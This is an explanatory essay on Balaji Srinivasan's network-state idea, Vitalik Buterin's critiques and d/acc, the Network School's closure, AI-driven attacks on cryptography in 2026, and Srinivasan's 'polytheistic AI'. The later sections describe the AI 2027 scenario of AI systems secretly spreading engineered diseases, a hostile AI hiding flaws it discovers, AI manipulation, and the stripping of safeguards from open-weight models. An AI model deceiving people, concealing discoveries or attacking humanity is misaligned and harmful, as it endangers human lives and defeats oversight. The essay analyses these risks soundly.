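# Balaji Srinivasan and Vitalik Buterin on network states, defensive technology and decentralized AI

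## The network state and Buterin's 2022 review of it

Balaji Srinivasan and Vitalik Buterin are prominent figures in the cryptocurrency industry who also write about politics and technology. Both distrust concentrated power, in governments or companies, and see cryptography and decentralization as protection against it. They disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is and who, if anyone, should restrain it. In 2022 they debated Srinivasan's proposal for what he calls a network state, an online community that acts collectively, buys land in many places and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition.

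Srinivasan is an investor and entrepreneur. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl, was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and became chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2018, after it bought his start-up. As Ang recounts in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (2026), Srinivasan argued in 2013 that the American technology industry should leave the country, and in 2022 he published a book, *The Network State*.

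Buterin co-founded Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) described as the world's second most valuable blockchain. He was 19 when he created it and has since become known for long essays on technology and government as well as his technical work.

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it under shared rules, so no single owner can secretly rewrite it. Bitcoin uses one mainly for payments, while Ethereum also runs smart contracts, which are small programs that hold digital assets and move them when certain conditions are met.

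### What counts as a network state

Srinivasan released the first version of his book on 4 July 2022. Nine days later, Buterin (2022) published a long review, *What do I think about network states?*, which starts from two of the book's definitions of a network state. The shorter one describes a "highly aligned online community" that can act together, pools its members' money to buy territory around the world, and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from existing states. The longer one adds a moral innovation, a sense of nationhood, a recognized founder, civil manners, a cryptocurrency, a government limited by a "social smart contract", a virtual capital, and a census on a blockchain to prove that the community is big and rich enough for other states to take seriously.

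Buterin thinks people of almost any political persuasion could support some version of the short definition. The long definition describes a particular design, and he points out that readers not already converted to crypto will struggle to see why a cryptocurrency is so fundamental to it.

Srinivasan defends each of his additions in the chapter *On Network States*. A moral innovation is a principle that members consider good and the rest of the world considers bad, or the reverse. It can be as modest as "sugar bad". He wants one because he believes communities with a mission outlast those formed for profit, and he cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that America's religious colonies survived winters that its commercial colonies did not. He wants a founder to make hard decisions when there is no consensus. Founders may share their authority, but he warns that power is easy to give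 away and hard to consolidate. The cryptocurrency is the basis for administration across national borders, including property registries, birth certificates and logins.

In Srinivasan's account, a network state has to be built in stages. A founder starts a "startup society", which becomes a "network union" once its members can act together online, then a "network archipelago" once they own buildings in several places, and a network state only when an existing government recognizes it. He compares this recognition to a company's listing on a stock exchange. Members sign a social smart contract, which gives an administrator limited control over their digital assets. If a member misbehaves, the society can hold an online trial, freeze the member's deposit and lock them out of its buildings. Srinivasan leaves physical crime, such as burglary, to the surrounding state until the society is recognized.

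Exit keeps such a government honest. It means the freedom to leave an institution and join or build another instead of trying to reform it. Srinivasan contrasts a "51% democracy", where a majority outvotes everyone else, with a "100% democracy", where every resident has chosen to come and may go at any time. In his scheme, the right to leave therefore serves much of the purpose that elections serve elsewhere.

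Buterin discusses two examples from the book that show how much a community can do without a government's help. The first is "Keto Kosher", a society against sugar. Its founder starts by recounting a history of bad official dietary advice, gathers followers online, and raises money from them for apartment buildings, gyms, and perhaps eventually small towns. The society bans sugar and processed food at the border. All of this is possible under ordinary property law, and Srinivasan says it needs no diplomatic recognition.

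The other is a zone free of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines. Its founding claim is that slow approvals have cost millions of lives, and its residents would accept more risk in return for earlier access to treatments. Such a zone needs a government's support. Abroad, that might come from a country such as Malta whose own regulator backs a new regime. Inside the United States, it would take a governor willing to declare a "sanctuary state" that does not enforce FDA rules. Landowners can set stricter rules on their own property, but most of the ambitious uses of a network state require exemptions from the law, which only a government can grant.

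### The three camps, and whether they matter

Much of the book is about world politics, which Srinivasan divides into three camps labeled NYT, CCP and BTC. NYT, named after *The New York Times*, is the American left-leaning establishment, which in Buterin's summary "basically runs the US" and does so incompetently. CCP, the Chinese Communist Party, can build things but is building a surveillance state. BTC, named after Bitcoin, includes the American right more broadly. It loves freedom but is too hostile to collective action to build anything. Srinivasan wants network states to combine NYT's moral energy, CCP's organization and BTC's love of liberty.

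Buterin expects many readers to reject this picture, including people who think that "wokeness" protects the vulnerable and people who worry about small countries like Ukraine that cannot defend themselves alone. He argues that they can still support network states, because improvements in American politics reach only about 4% of the world's population, governance in many rich countries is sclerotic, and a place to try other arrangements is a useful backup even for someone who likes the existing order. He also acknowledges the opposing argument that if everyone's first response to a national problem is to leave, nobody remains to maintain the country. Network states depend on infrastructure that countries maintain. He is friendly to network states, "though with a lot of caveats".

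### Buterin's verdict

The two men largely agree on the link with cryptocurrency. Buterin mainly argues that blockchains and network states are both attempts to "create a new root". A corporation is not a root, because national courts have the final say in its internal disputes. A blockchain is meant to settle disputes without a state, either through the logic of its smart contracts or through the freedom to "fork", which means copying the system and continuing under different rules. He does not consider this full sovereignty, which he thinks is possible only for perhaps five countries with nuclear weapons or highly self-sufficient economies. Individual users of a blockchain are exposed to national regulation, and enclaves of a network state "even more so".

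Buterin would like to live in Keto Kosher, but he is most excited by the chance to try out rules. Some zones could serve people with unusual priorities, for instance by legalizing more psychoactive substances. Others could pursue ordinary priorities by better means, such as a tax on pollution instead of detailed environmental regulation, or compulsory liability insurance instead of licences. He argues that political ideas normally have to win a public debate before anyone tries them, which favours people who argue well, while small zones would let people judge ideas by their results.

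Buterin first objects to the founder's power. He accepts central control for a small project, but thinks Mark Zuckerberg running a start-up is very different from Mark Zuckerberg running a service with billions of users. Freedom to leave does not solve this, he argues, because people stay where everyone else is. He also complains that Srinivasan's long definition of a network state requires a founder and provides no route to wider participation. Srinivasan comes close to conceding the point in his chapter. He argues that a company's internal government is no concern of outsiders so long as people can opt out, but admits that Google may be too pervasive to opt out of and treats it as an exception. Buterin thinks this exception is the case that matters, because a successful network state will become hard to leave. The Collective Intelligence Project, in *We need network societies, not network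 states*, criticizes Srinivasan's plan more broadly for enforcing a morality and drifting towards homogeneity and hierarchy, when the strength of networks lies in openness to many participants.

Buterin then asks who could leave. He counts 42 countries that offer visas to "digital nomads", people who work remotely and move often, and the wealthy can buy a second passport. Neither option is open to the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Buterin thinks group exit could be the most humane answer to oppression, better than sanctions or invasion, but only if some country would take the people who left. He admits that he has no solution within the network state model and turns to ordinary political campaigns for looser immigration laws.

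Exit also offers no defense against an army. Writing five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Buterin quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued that rich people who move to small, safe countries still rely on powerful states to keep those countries safe. Buterin considers the reply that if Russians had been equally ready to leave, there would have been no army to invade with. But he warns that free societies may come to rely on exit while centralized states suppress it, demand loyalty and overrun the free societies.

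The last problem Buterin raises is harm that crosses borders. A hundred lightly regulated laboratories around the world would make a dangerous invention harder to stop. His partial answer is to use network states to promote protective technology, such as air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light and fast vaccine development. This idea later grew into d/acc, his programme for speeding up defensive technologies. But he writes that no such defence exists against a hostile superintelligent AI, and that some weapons need international bans. He concludes that the sovereignty of network states should not be absolute.

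To address these worries, Buterin proposes that residents automatically gain more say as a network state grows, and that votes be allotted by person rather than by coin, because coin voting gives the rich control. He also suggests that a network state could bind itself to consider its neighbours, for example by giving 20% of the votes to randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. Even with these changes, he says, the world would need "some other way to help everyone else".

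Srinivasan replied on Twitter that the concept was flexible enough to take in the proposed edits and was "very much a toolbox rather than a manifesto", as Levin reports in *Buterin Likes the Idea of 'Network States' Built Around the Blockchain*. That is fair for some of the edits, since his chapter already lets a founder divide up authority and accepts any form of government to which the governed consent. It is less consistent with another part of the chapter, which removes the elements of the definition one by one, including the founder, to show how each removal breaks it. Flexibility about internal rules also doesn't help with the Rohingya or with armies, where Buterin's complaint was about the world outside the community.

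### Zuzalu, and four things a community might want

Econlib's *Balaji-land* raises a simpler doubt. It asks how a homeowner in Silver Spring, Maryland, who joins a network state is supposed to stop paying county, state and federal taxes, and finds no answer in the book. Until a network state is recognized, its members are still subject to the laws of the countries where they live. Srinivasan's and Buterin's own experiments give some idea of what that means in practice.

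In the opening episode of *The Network State Podcast*, *Vitalik on Starting New Countries, Upgrading Ethereum, and Improving Yourself* (2023), Srinivasan asked Buterin what new country he would start. Buterin said he would rather start with a city inside an existing country, because a bid for sovereignty brings diplomatic risks that only a large community can bear. Srinivasan then said that most people start with land or a constitution but should start with the people.

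Zuzalu opened the following month, on 25 March 2023. Some 200 people lived together for two months in a Montenegrin resort, where the organizers rented about a hundred apartments cheaply out of season. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) describes the format as a midpoint between a hacker house, which lasts for months but holds ten or twenty people, and a conference, which draws thousands for a week. The guests were mostly Ethereum developers, longevity researchers and European rationalists. Unlike a four-day conference, he writes, a two-month stay is one's life and not a break from it. Residents formed habits such as daily cold plunges, shared cooking and karaoke. They also tested Zupass, a system that let them prove they belonged to Zuzalu without revealing who they were.

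Zuzalu went well as a trial of community but showed very little about government. Network School's page on *Zuzalu*, on one of Srinivasan's sites, credits it with pioneering the "popup city" and inspiring many successors. But nobody even considered running it through a DAO, an organization whose rules and votes live on a blockchain. Few families came, about a third of the guests were already digital nomads, and Buterin admits that even those without money, who received subsidies, were well connected. He had also become less hopeful about exit as a political force. He noted that less than 1% of Russia's population had left since the invasion, so emigration was far from a solution to geopolitical problems.

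Zuzalu could manage without special treatment from Montenegro because it needed only rooms, a restaurant and permission for its guests to enter. In his 2024 essay *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, Buterin examines how far this holds for other communities and distinguishes four reasons for starting one.

| Thesis | Whom it serves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
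| Free city-state | Entrepreneurs in unusual businesses, often biotechnology | Legal autonomy or exemptions, infrastructure |
| Satellite town | Individuals and families who work remotely | Low costs, good planning, a large city nearby |
| Exiles | People escaping other countries | Visas and a welcome |
| Nomads | Mostly young people who work and learn | Company with similar interests, often visas |

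Buterin thinks the free city-state carries the most risk for the host country because it is the only type that needs many laws of its own. He stresses the reputational risk, since a community may do something that voters or foreign governments dislike, and the ruling party takes the blame. For exiles and nomads, he suggests that a country approve a community as a whole and let it fill a fixed number of visa slots.

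By December 2025 Buterin had largely given up on new countries. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he observes that popups tended over time to drop both their novel forms of government and their search for legal autonomy, since a 30-day gathering needs neither. They were also getting shorter and blander, and he now wanted permanent sites. For new laws he looked to "zones" inside existing states, because countries hardly ever cede sovereignty over even small patches of land. A zone can offer its host a continuing return. Próspera, a zone in Honduras with around 100 residents, pays the government 12% of its tax revenue. Buterin also wrote that countries should not be able to "rugpull" a zone when their politics change, using crypto slang for backers suddenly abandoning a project and leaving everyone else with the loss.

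### The Network School and its closure

Seven months later, something similar happened to Srinivasan. He had launched Network School in 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese-built development in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. It occupied a hotel and offered rooms, meals, a gym, workshops and hackathons for about $1,500 a month. CTech reports a first intake of 128 people, based on Srinivasan's figures, and says the project grew to several hundred guests at a time. In Buterin's terms, it was a community of nomads. Buterin's 2025 essay mentions it as a permanent site that hosted popups, and adds that many Zuzalu regulars felt out of place there even though the principles looked similar on paper.

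Official relations seemed good in the spring of 2026. Malaysia's digital minister visited in April and, as Ang reports, called the campus an "emerging destination for global technology talent". In May, Malay Mail (2026) reported on closed-door talks at which Srinivasan showed a redesigned version of the country's visa application platform and suggested fast-track visas for participants. Buterin had recommended a similar idea two years earlier.

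On 10 July a pro-Palestinian group accused the school of bringing in Israelis. Malaysia does not recognize Israel and generally bars holders of its passports, and the group claimed that some participants had entered on second passports from other countries. Srinivasan had in 2023 described his strategy of acquiring land and seeking self-determination as "tech Zionism", which did not help the school. The authorities opened an investigation. By 17 July the school had suspended its expansion plans, according to CNA's *Forest City's Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026), in which local people said the school had been good for business. On 21 July the city council revoked the school's licence. The Star's *Network School closed in Johor* (2026) reports that officers sealed one of the buildings the next day.

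The investigation found no violations involving travel documents. The council said the school had broken its licensing conditions and was running activities that did not match its licence for office use. The school may well have done so, but it had operated since 2024, a minister had praised it in April, and the order came eleven days after the accusation, so it is hard to believe that the licence would have drawn attention without the politics. Either way, the project depended on its host authorities, and friendly relations with a national ministry did not protect it from a city council acting with the state government's support. Analysts in CNA's *What Network School's closure tells foreign investors about doing business in Malaysia* (2026) likewise pointed to the country's several layers of regulation and its political sensitivities.

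The case also complicates Buterin's four theses. He expected the gravest reputational risk to come from communities that ask for the most autonomy. Network School had almost no autonomy, and its hosts were embarrassed by the alleged nationality of some guests and a phrase its founder had used. Buterin's essay also acknowledges that a community is more conspicuous than scattered individuals and can cause friction for that reason alone, which seems to explain what happened better.

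Srinivasan's own remedy was exit, and it worked quickly for him. On 22 July, the day after the revocation, he was in Kazakhstan signing a five-year memorandum of understanding with its Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development and promising a new campus with expedited visas. Exit was harder for the residents, several of whom told CNA, in *'Hopes dashed'* (2026), that they were cutting their stays short and going home. The book's protection against a hostile government is an archipelago of properties in many countries, so that members can bear the loss of one, but in July 2026 they had no second home ready. The Kazakh agreement, as Ang describes it, covers events, hackathons and possibly a conference. It does not mention legal autonomy, and it leaves the school as dependent on a host as before.

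## Defensive technology: d/acc and the shared faith in cryptography

Buterin's 2022 review had suggested that network states could promote air filtering and fast vaccines. Sixteen months later, in his essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that the whole world should prioritize such technology. He called this programme d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, without concentrating power. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

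He was responding to Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm where Srinivasan had once been a partner. In October 2023 Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for faith in technology and in markets as the way to build it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers at the same time with a similar demand to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible.

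Buterin agrees with much of this. He points out that life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the two world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he thinks delaying useful technology by even a decade does great harm. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate public and private effort. He concludes that people have to choose the direction of technology as well as its speed. He is also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, because it seems to depend on the strongest military power always being one of the good guys.

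### Why easy defence might favour freedom

The political argument for d/acc starts with geography. Switzerland is hard to invade and easy to trade with. The hill peoples of Zomia, in upland Southeast Asia, stayed beyond the reach of states partly because of their mountains. The Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and Buterin calls it the opposite of a governance utopia. He wants technology to give everyone some of the protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

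Buterin expects similar benefits within countries. The faster a society can make vaccines, the less reason it has to go after people who spread disease, and secure software reduces the need to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. At his suggestion, Gitcoin, a programme that funds Ethereum projects according to how widely people support them, let donors pay to reduce a project's funding. Many users hated it, and he took this as a sign that decentralized groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones. Defensive tools appeal to him partly because they often make it unnecessary to decide whom to punish.

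The history is less one-sided than he suggests. Medieval castles also favoured defence, and they protected lords from their peasants as well as from their kings. A dictatorship may last longer if nobody can invade it. Easy defence helps freedom only if ordinary people control the means of defence, so decentralization matters to d/acc at least as much as defence does.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms includes large-scale physical defence and defence against disease. In the world of bits, he distinguishes cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, from information defence, where they often can't.

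For physical defence, Buterin puts resilient infrastructure ahead of missile shields, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion.

His biological programme aims to make a remedy widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. Automatic monitoring would detect the outbreak, and local manufacturers would make an open-source vaccine that people could take as a nasal spray. Cleaner indoor air would slow the spread in the meantime. Balvi, a fund that began with a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, supports such work and requires its projects to be open source.

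In cyber defence, Buterin's favourite tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Governments put a digital signature on the data in modern passports. A citizen can use that signature to prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. The site can then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting anyone's name.

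For information defence, Buterin recommends Community Notes, which lets Twitter (now X) users add corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve, rather than those with the most votes. He admits to some "shoehorning" here, since many such tools help well-meaning people reach agreement rather than defend against an obvious attacker.

Two of these four examples depend on companies controlled by Elon Musk. Unlike the Community Notes algorithm, which anyone can copy, Starlink's satellite fleet is hard to replicate, and Ukraine stays connected only as long as Starlink's owner allows. Starlink is good evidence that technology can strengthen defence, but it gives little support to the claim that defence can work without central control.

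### Tools for everyone or a place to go

Both men look to cryptography for protection, but they differ on whom to protect. Srinivasan offers exit to a new community, such as a sugar-free town, whose benefits go to its residents. Buterin wants tools that also help people who never move or join anything, such as an air filter in a school that protects every child in the room.

Srinivasan's approach is easier to fund, because residents pay rent or membership fees and a successful community can support itself. Buterin tells developers to build profitable things, but some of the defences he values most are public goods that markets tend to neglect. Few people will pay for a vaccine pipeline that protects everyone, and a fund that started with a lucky holding of Shiba Inu coins is not a model others can easily follow.

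The two men also use cryptography differently. Srinivasan's census and social smart contract give a community information about its members and power over their deposits, which can strengthen its government. Buterin's passport proof is meant to let people participate while revealing as little as possible, which can protect them from a community's government.

### Can cryptography hold AI back?

Srinivasan argues in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that crypto can constrain AI because AI is probabilistic while crypto is deterministic. He sums this up as "crypto is roughly what AI can't do". He says AI can get past the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but it "can't fake onchain balances" or solve cryptographic equations.

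This treats three different kinds of attack as one. The first is faking an entry in the ledger, and here Srinivasan is largely right. Each transfer carries a digital signature that only someone with the owner's secret key should be able to produce. Many computers check each transfer and reject it if the signature is invalid or the owner doesn't have enough money. An AI can produce a perfect picture of a bank balance, but the picture doesn't change the records on those computers. To create a false entry, an attacker would have to forge a signature or control enough of the network to rewrite the record.

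Forging a signature means breaking the cryptography, for instance by working out a secret key from the public one. Srinivasan writes that AI "(provably)" can't do this, but nobody has proved this for the public-key systems in common use. People trust those systems because experts have failed for decades to break them, and that record is less reassuring once AI can find mathematics that the experts missed. Srinivasan adds that AI's limits may be overcome in the future, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with "provably".

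An attacker can exploit faulty software without breaking the cryptography. In 2016 someone drained The DAO, a large investment fund on Ethereum, by exploiting a mistake in its smart contract. The cryptography worked, and the ledger recorded the theft as a series of valid transfers. Running a contract deterministically doesn't protect its users if the code is wrong. Most users then agreed to change the ledger to return the money. Buterin noted in 2023 that most cryptocurrency had stayed safe for over a decade, although anyone who could hack into users' wallets could steal it anonymously. That record is encouraging, but most of the attackers were human, so it may not show how well cryptocurrency would withstand attacks by AI.

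### What AI weakened in 2026

The first major test of Srinivasan's claim about ciphers came on 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published new attacks on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards for resisting quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids appear to be extremely hard to solve, and a cipher can rely on one of them for its security. The new standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the cipher more efficient but might also help an attacker.

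Anthropic had found a way to exploit that structure using a quantum computer. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers who saw the work in advance, the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of components, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of each component. In a simplified comparison, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of steps from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸ if it grew as 2ⁿ, but only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ if it grew as n to the power log₂ n.

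This comparison leaves out the enormous resources the real attack would require. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main standards. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are hopelessly impractical. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Separately, other researchers had used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, to make ordinary attacks slightly faster in theory. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now,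 since a hasty change was riskier than the attack.

On 2 December the American government issued a more worrying warning. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", did not name the systems, and left it unclear whether they meant Anthropic's published work. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods not approved for government use, some of which are common in websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not claim that anyone had broken these methods. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

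Eight companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a faster move to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies urged the same. The next day NIST (2026), the American standards institute, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Moving to lattices still makes sense even though AI has just found a new way to attack them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack would need. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

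Rumours soon went beyond the official statements. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken" in the technical sense, which doesn't necessarily mean anyone can attack it in practice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list that ordinary computers might be able to attack 256-bit curves. Officials have confirmed neither claim. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

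| Systems | What the public record supported in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | AI improved the attacks in theory, but no practical attack exists |
| Unstructured lattices | Anthropic found no better attack and some new support for their security |
| 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 | Unconfirmed reports of a weakness |
| RSA | No confirmed new weakness, though a large quantum computer could break it |
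| The systems in the private disclosures | A weakness of unknown kind in cryptography now in use |

Any weakness in 256-bit curves would matter a great deal to both men, because Bitcoin and Ethereum users sign their transfers with a curve of that size. Their curve is not P-256, so an attack on one might not work on the other. But if an attack worked on theirs, a thief could sign as the owner and the network would accept the transfer.

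Buterin had been more cautious than Srinivasan about this. In October, he warned that AI could weaken the cryptography protecting digital assets, private communications and blockchains (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By early December he thought complete breaks of existing algorithms unlikely but expected some systems to need longer keys, which would make them slower. He also points out in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* that a complicated algorithm can take more work to run than it saves, which fits Anthropic's attack well. He expects a severe event to be a one-time shock followed by stronger protection, rather than an endless series of failures.

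He may be right, but longer keys help only if they come from adding components to a structured lattice rather than enlarging each one, because Anthropic's attack gains its advantage as each component gets bigger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed and add more components, so they can still be strengthened. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends combining ciphers based on different kinds of mathematics and designing systems so that a cipher can be replaced quickly. This is particularly hard for a blockchain, because no owner can order everyone to upgrade.

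The episode also put a central authority back in charge of cryptographic knowledge. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the NSA had shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed that future researchers hold security clearances and give it a "first look" at their findings. Under that proposal, blockchain users would depend on a secretive agency and a few companies to tell them whether their signatures were still safe. The government was restraining AI to protect cryptography, which Srinivasan had expected to constrain AI.

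### Can defence keep up?

d/acc assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires how Buterin combines ideas that often seem to conflict, but raises the problem that many technologies serve both purposes. Buterin's own essay contains a good example. He warns that anyone can send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the synthesized material within five days. That speed is dangerous in the hands of someone designing a virus, but a one-month vaccine pipeline would need it too.

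Buterin replies that unclear cases don't discredit the principle, any more than disputes about taxes make "freedom" a useless idea. Nuclear weapons favour attack, he writes, while nuclear power benefits people and is roughly neutral. His answer is fair for air filters, which are very hard to turn into weapons, but less convincing for AI, which is likely to become the most important tool for both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a cipher can help defenders replace the cipher or help a thief exploit the flaw, depending on who learns of it first.

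A harder question is whether any defence could work against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 2022 Buterin wrote that he knew of no such defence. He was more hopeful in July 2025, when he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In one of its endings, AI systems secretly infect most of humanity with engineered diseases and then trigger them all at once. Buterin objected that the attacking AI gains extraordinary new powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve.

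Against a biological attack, he pointed to cleaner air, constant monitoring for pathogens and much better medicine, all of which the rapid progress in the scenario should make possible. Against hacking, he argued that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because developers can use AI to find and fix bugs before they release their software. Against persuasion, he proposed that people have their own AI assistants, running on devices they control, to examine what they see and warn them of manipulation. Such an assistant could be somewhat weaker than the AI doing the persuading and still be useful.

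Critics answer that a superintelligence would look for attacks that people hadn't prepared for, and that one success might be enough. Some readers of the 2023 essay had similarly objected that smog and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage over decades, which gave people time to respond, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no second chance. Buterin can reply that good defences work against whole classes of attack. Clean air helps against airborne diseases nobody has thought of, and software with fewer bugs is harder for any hacker to attack, but neither helps against attacks that don't involve air or software.

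The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 lend some support to the critics. Anthropic and OpenAI now say that the undisclosed weaknesses "have always existed", yet years of public research had not revealed them. Reassuringly, the companies told the government before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws, but they could do so because they controlled the AI systems and chose to share what they found. A hostile AI would have kept the discovery secret, and Buterin's defences would then depend on other people finding the same flaw with AI that was nearly as capable.

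## Many AIs or one: Srinivasan's polytheistic AI and Buterin's objection

Buterin's defences work best if the defenders have AI about as good as the attacker's. Srinivasan expects they will. He calls this polytheistic AI, a world in which many strong AI systems, built by different groups, balance one another. The opposite is monotheistic AI, in which a single system becomes far more powerful than all the others. Buterin finds the polytheistic idea interesting but doubts the balance would last.

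### Srinivasan's argument

Srinivasan explained his view in December 2023 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, a long interview with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz. He condensed it in 2025 in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The argument has four premises:

1. Many rival groups have built strong AI models.
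2. These models have similar abilities, so no group has a large lead.
3. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread those abilities to everyone else.
4. AI amplifies the people who prompt it and check its work, and doesn't act independently of them.

Srinivasan concludes that combinations of people and AI will balance one another, and that no single AI will "turn us all into paperclips". The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to do it.

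In 2025 Srinivasan based the first two premises on observable market conditions. In 2023 he had also given a political reason to expect the rivalry to continue. China insists on controlling its own version of each important technology, so he expected at least one American and one Chinese AI. India and the cryptocurrency world would add others, because neither wants to depend on Washington or Beijing. He wanted AI to spread as widely as possible, since "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage".

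Labenz asked whether it would also be wise to send every home a kit for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Srinivasan agreed that one bad option doesn't make its opposite good. He then explained why he distrusts the American and Chinese governments, but never said why AI is safer to hand out than the kits.

He was still confident in his June 2026 conference talk, *Personal, Private, Programmable*. He said open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, partly because of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. But he also said that attackers have the advantage over anyone who keeps data in a public cloud, because they need to succeed only once. If he is right, giving both sides equally good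 AI doesn't produce a balance. His remedy is to move data onto private computers or well-tested blockchains, but this protects only people who can move their data.

Srinivasan calls his fourth premise "amplified intelligence". He wrote in 2025 that AI agents couldn't set complex goals or properly check their own results, so "the smarter you are, the smarter the AI is". In the 2023 interview he traced this partnership between people and their tools back to the first fires. Cooking did some of the work of digestion, which left more energy for the brain, and people have depended on tools ever since. He therefore expected AI to produce another 20 or 30 people as formidable as Elon Musk, rather than an artificial Musk with plans of its own.

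Even if this is true, it doesn't lead to a balance. If a tool triples everyone's ability, the difference between someone who starts at 1 and someone who starts at 2 grows from 1 to 3. Srinivasan suggested that the multiplier might be larger for more intelligent people, which would widen the gap further.

### What Srinivasan thinks AI can't do

Srinivasan describes today's AI as "constrained". Besides cryptography, he lists economic, practical and physical limits, and a mathematical one that comes from chaos.

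The economic limit is that using a model costs money and many models compete, but competition lowers the price and so makes cost less of a limit. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, on its page *Open-weight models*, that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which would deter few criminals.

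Srinivasan argues that AI works "middle-to-middle" in practice, meaning that a person has to write the prompt at the start and verify the result at the end. He was still making this case in April 2026, when he said in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026) that AI makes things easier to create but harder to check. He also thinks AI turns everyone into a chief executive.

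Srinivasan's physical argument is that an AI could kill people only by acting through other people or machines. People have their own interests, and an AI directing a thousand of them would have as much trouble keeping them loyal as any employer. Robots would obey, but in 2023 there weren't enough of them, and he expected their owners to lock them with separate cryptographic keys so that no AI could seize them all. To survive without human help, an AI would need robots that could mine ore and build data centres. Until then, Apple, Google and Microsoft could shut down a rogue program by sending an update to a billion devices.

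That off switch is an odd thing for an advocate of decentralization to rely on, since it works only because a few companies control most of the world's devices. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it to their own machines. Srinivasan suggests that anyone with the weights could look for inputs that make the model fail, much as researchers beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that a good human player would easily defeat. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

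Labenz answered that an AI might not need to attack anyone, since people have driven many species to extinction just by taking over their land. Srinivasan took this as a warning about lost jobs. He expected job losses on a massive scale but said that such disruption still belonged to the "normal world". His reply misses Labenz's point, because the species died out even though nobody was trying to kill them.

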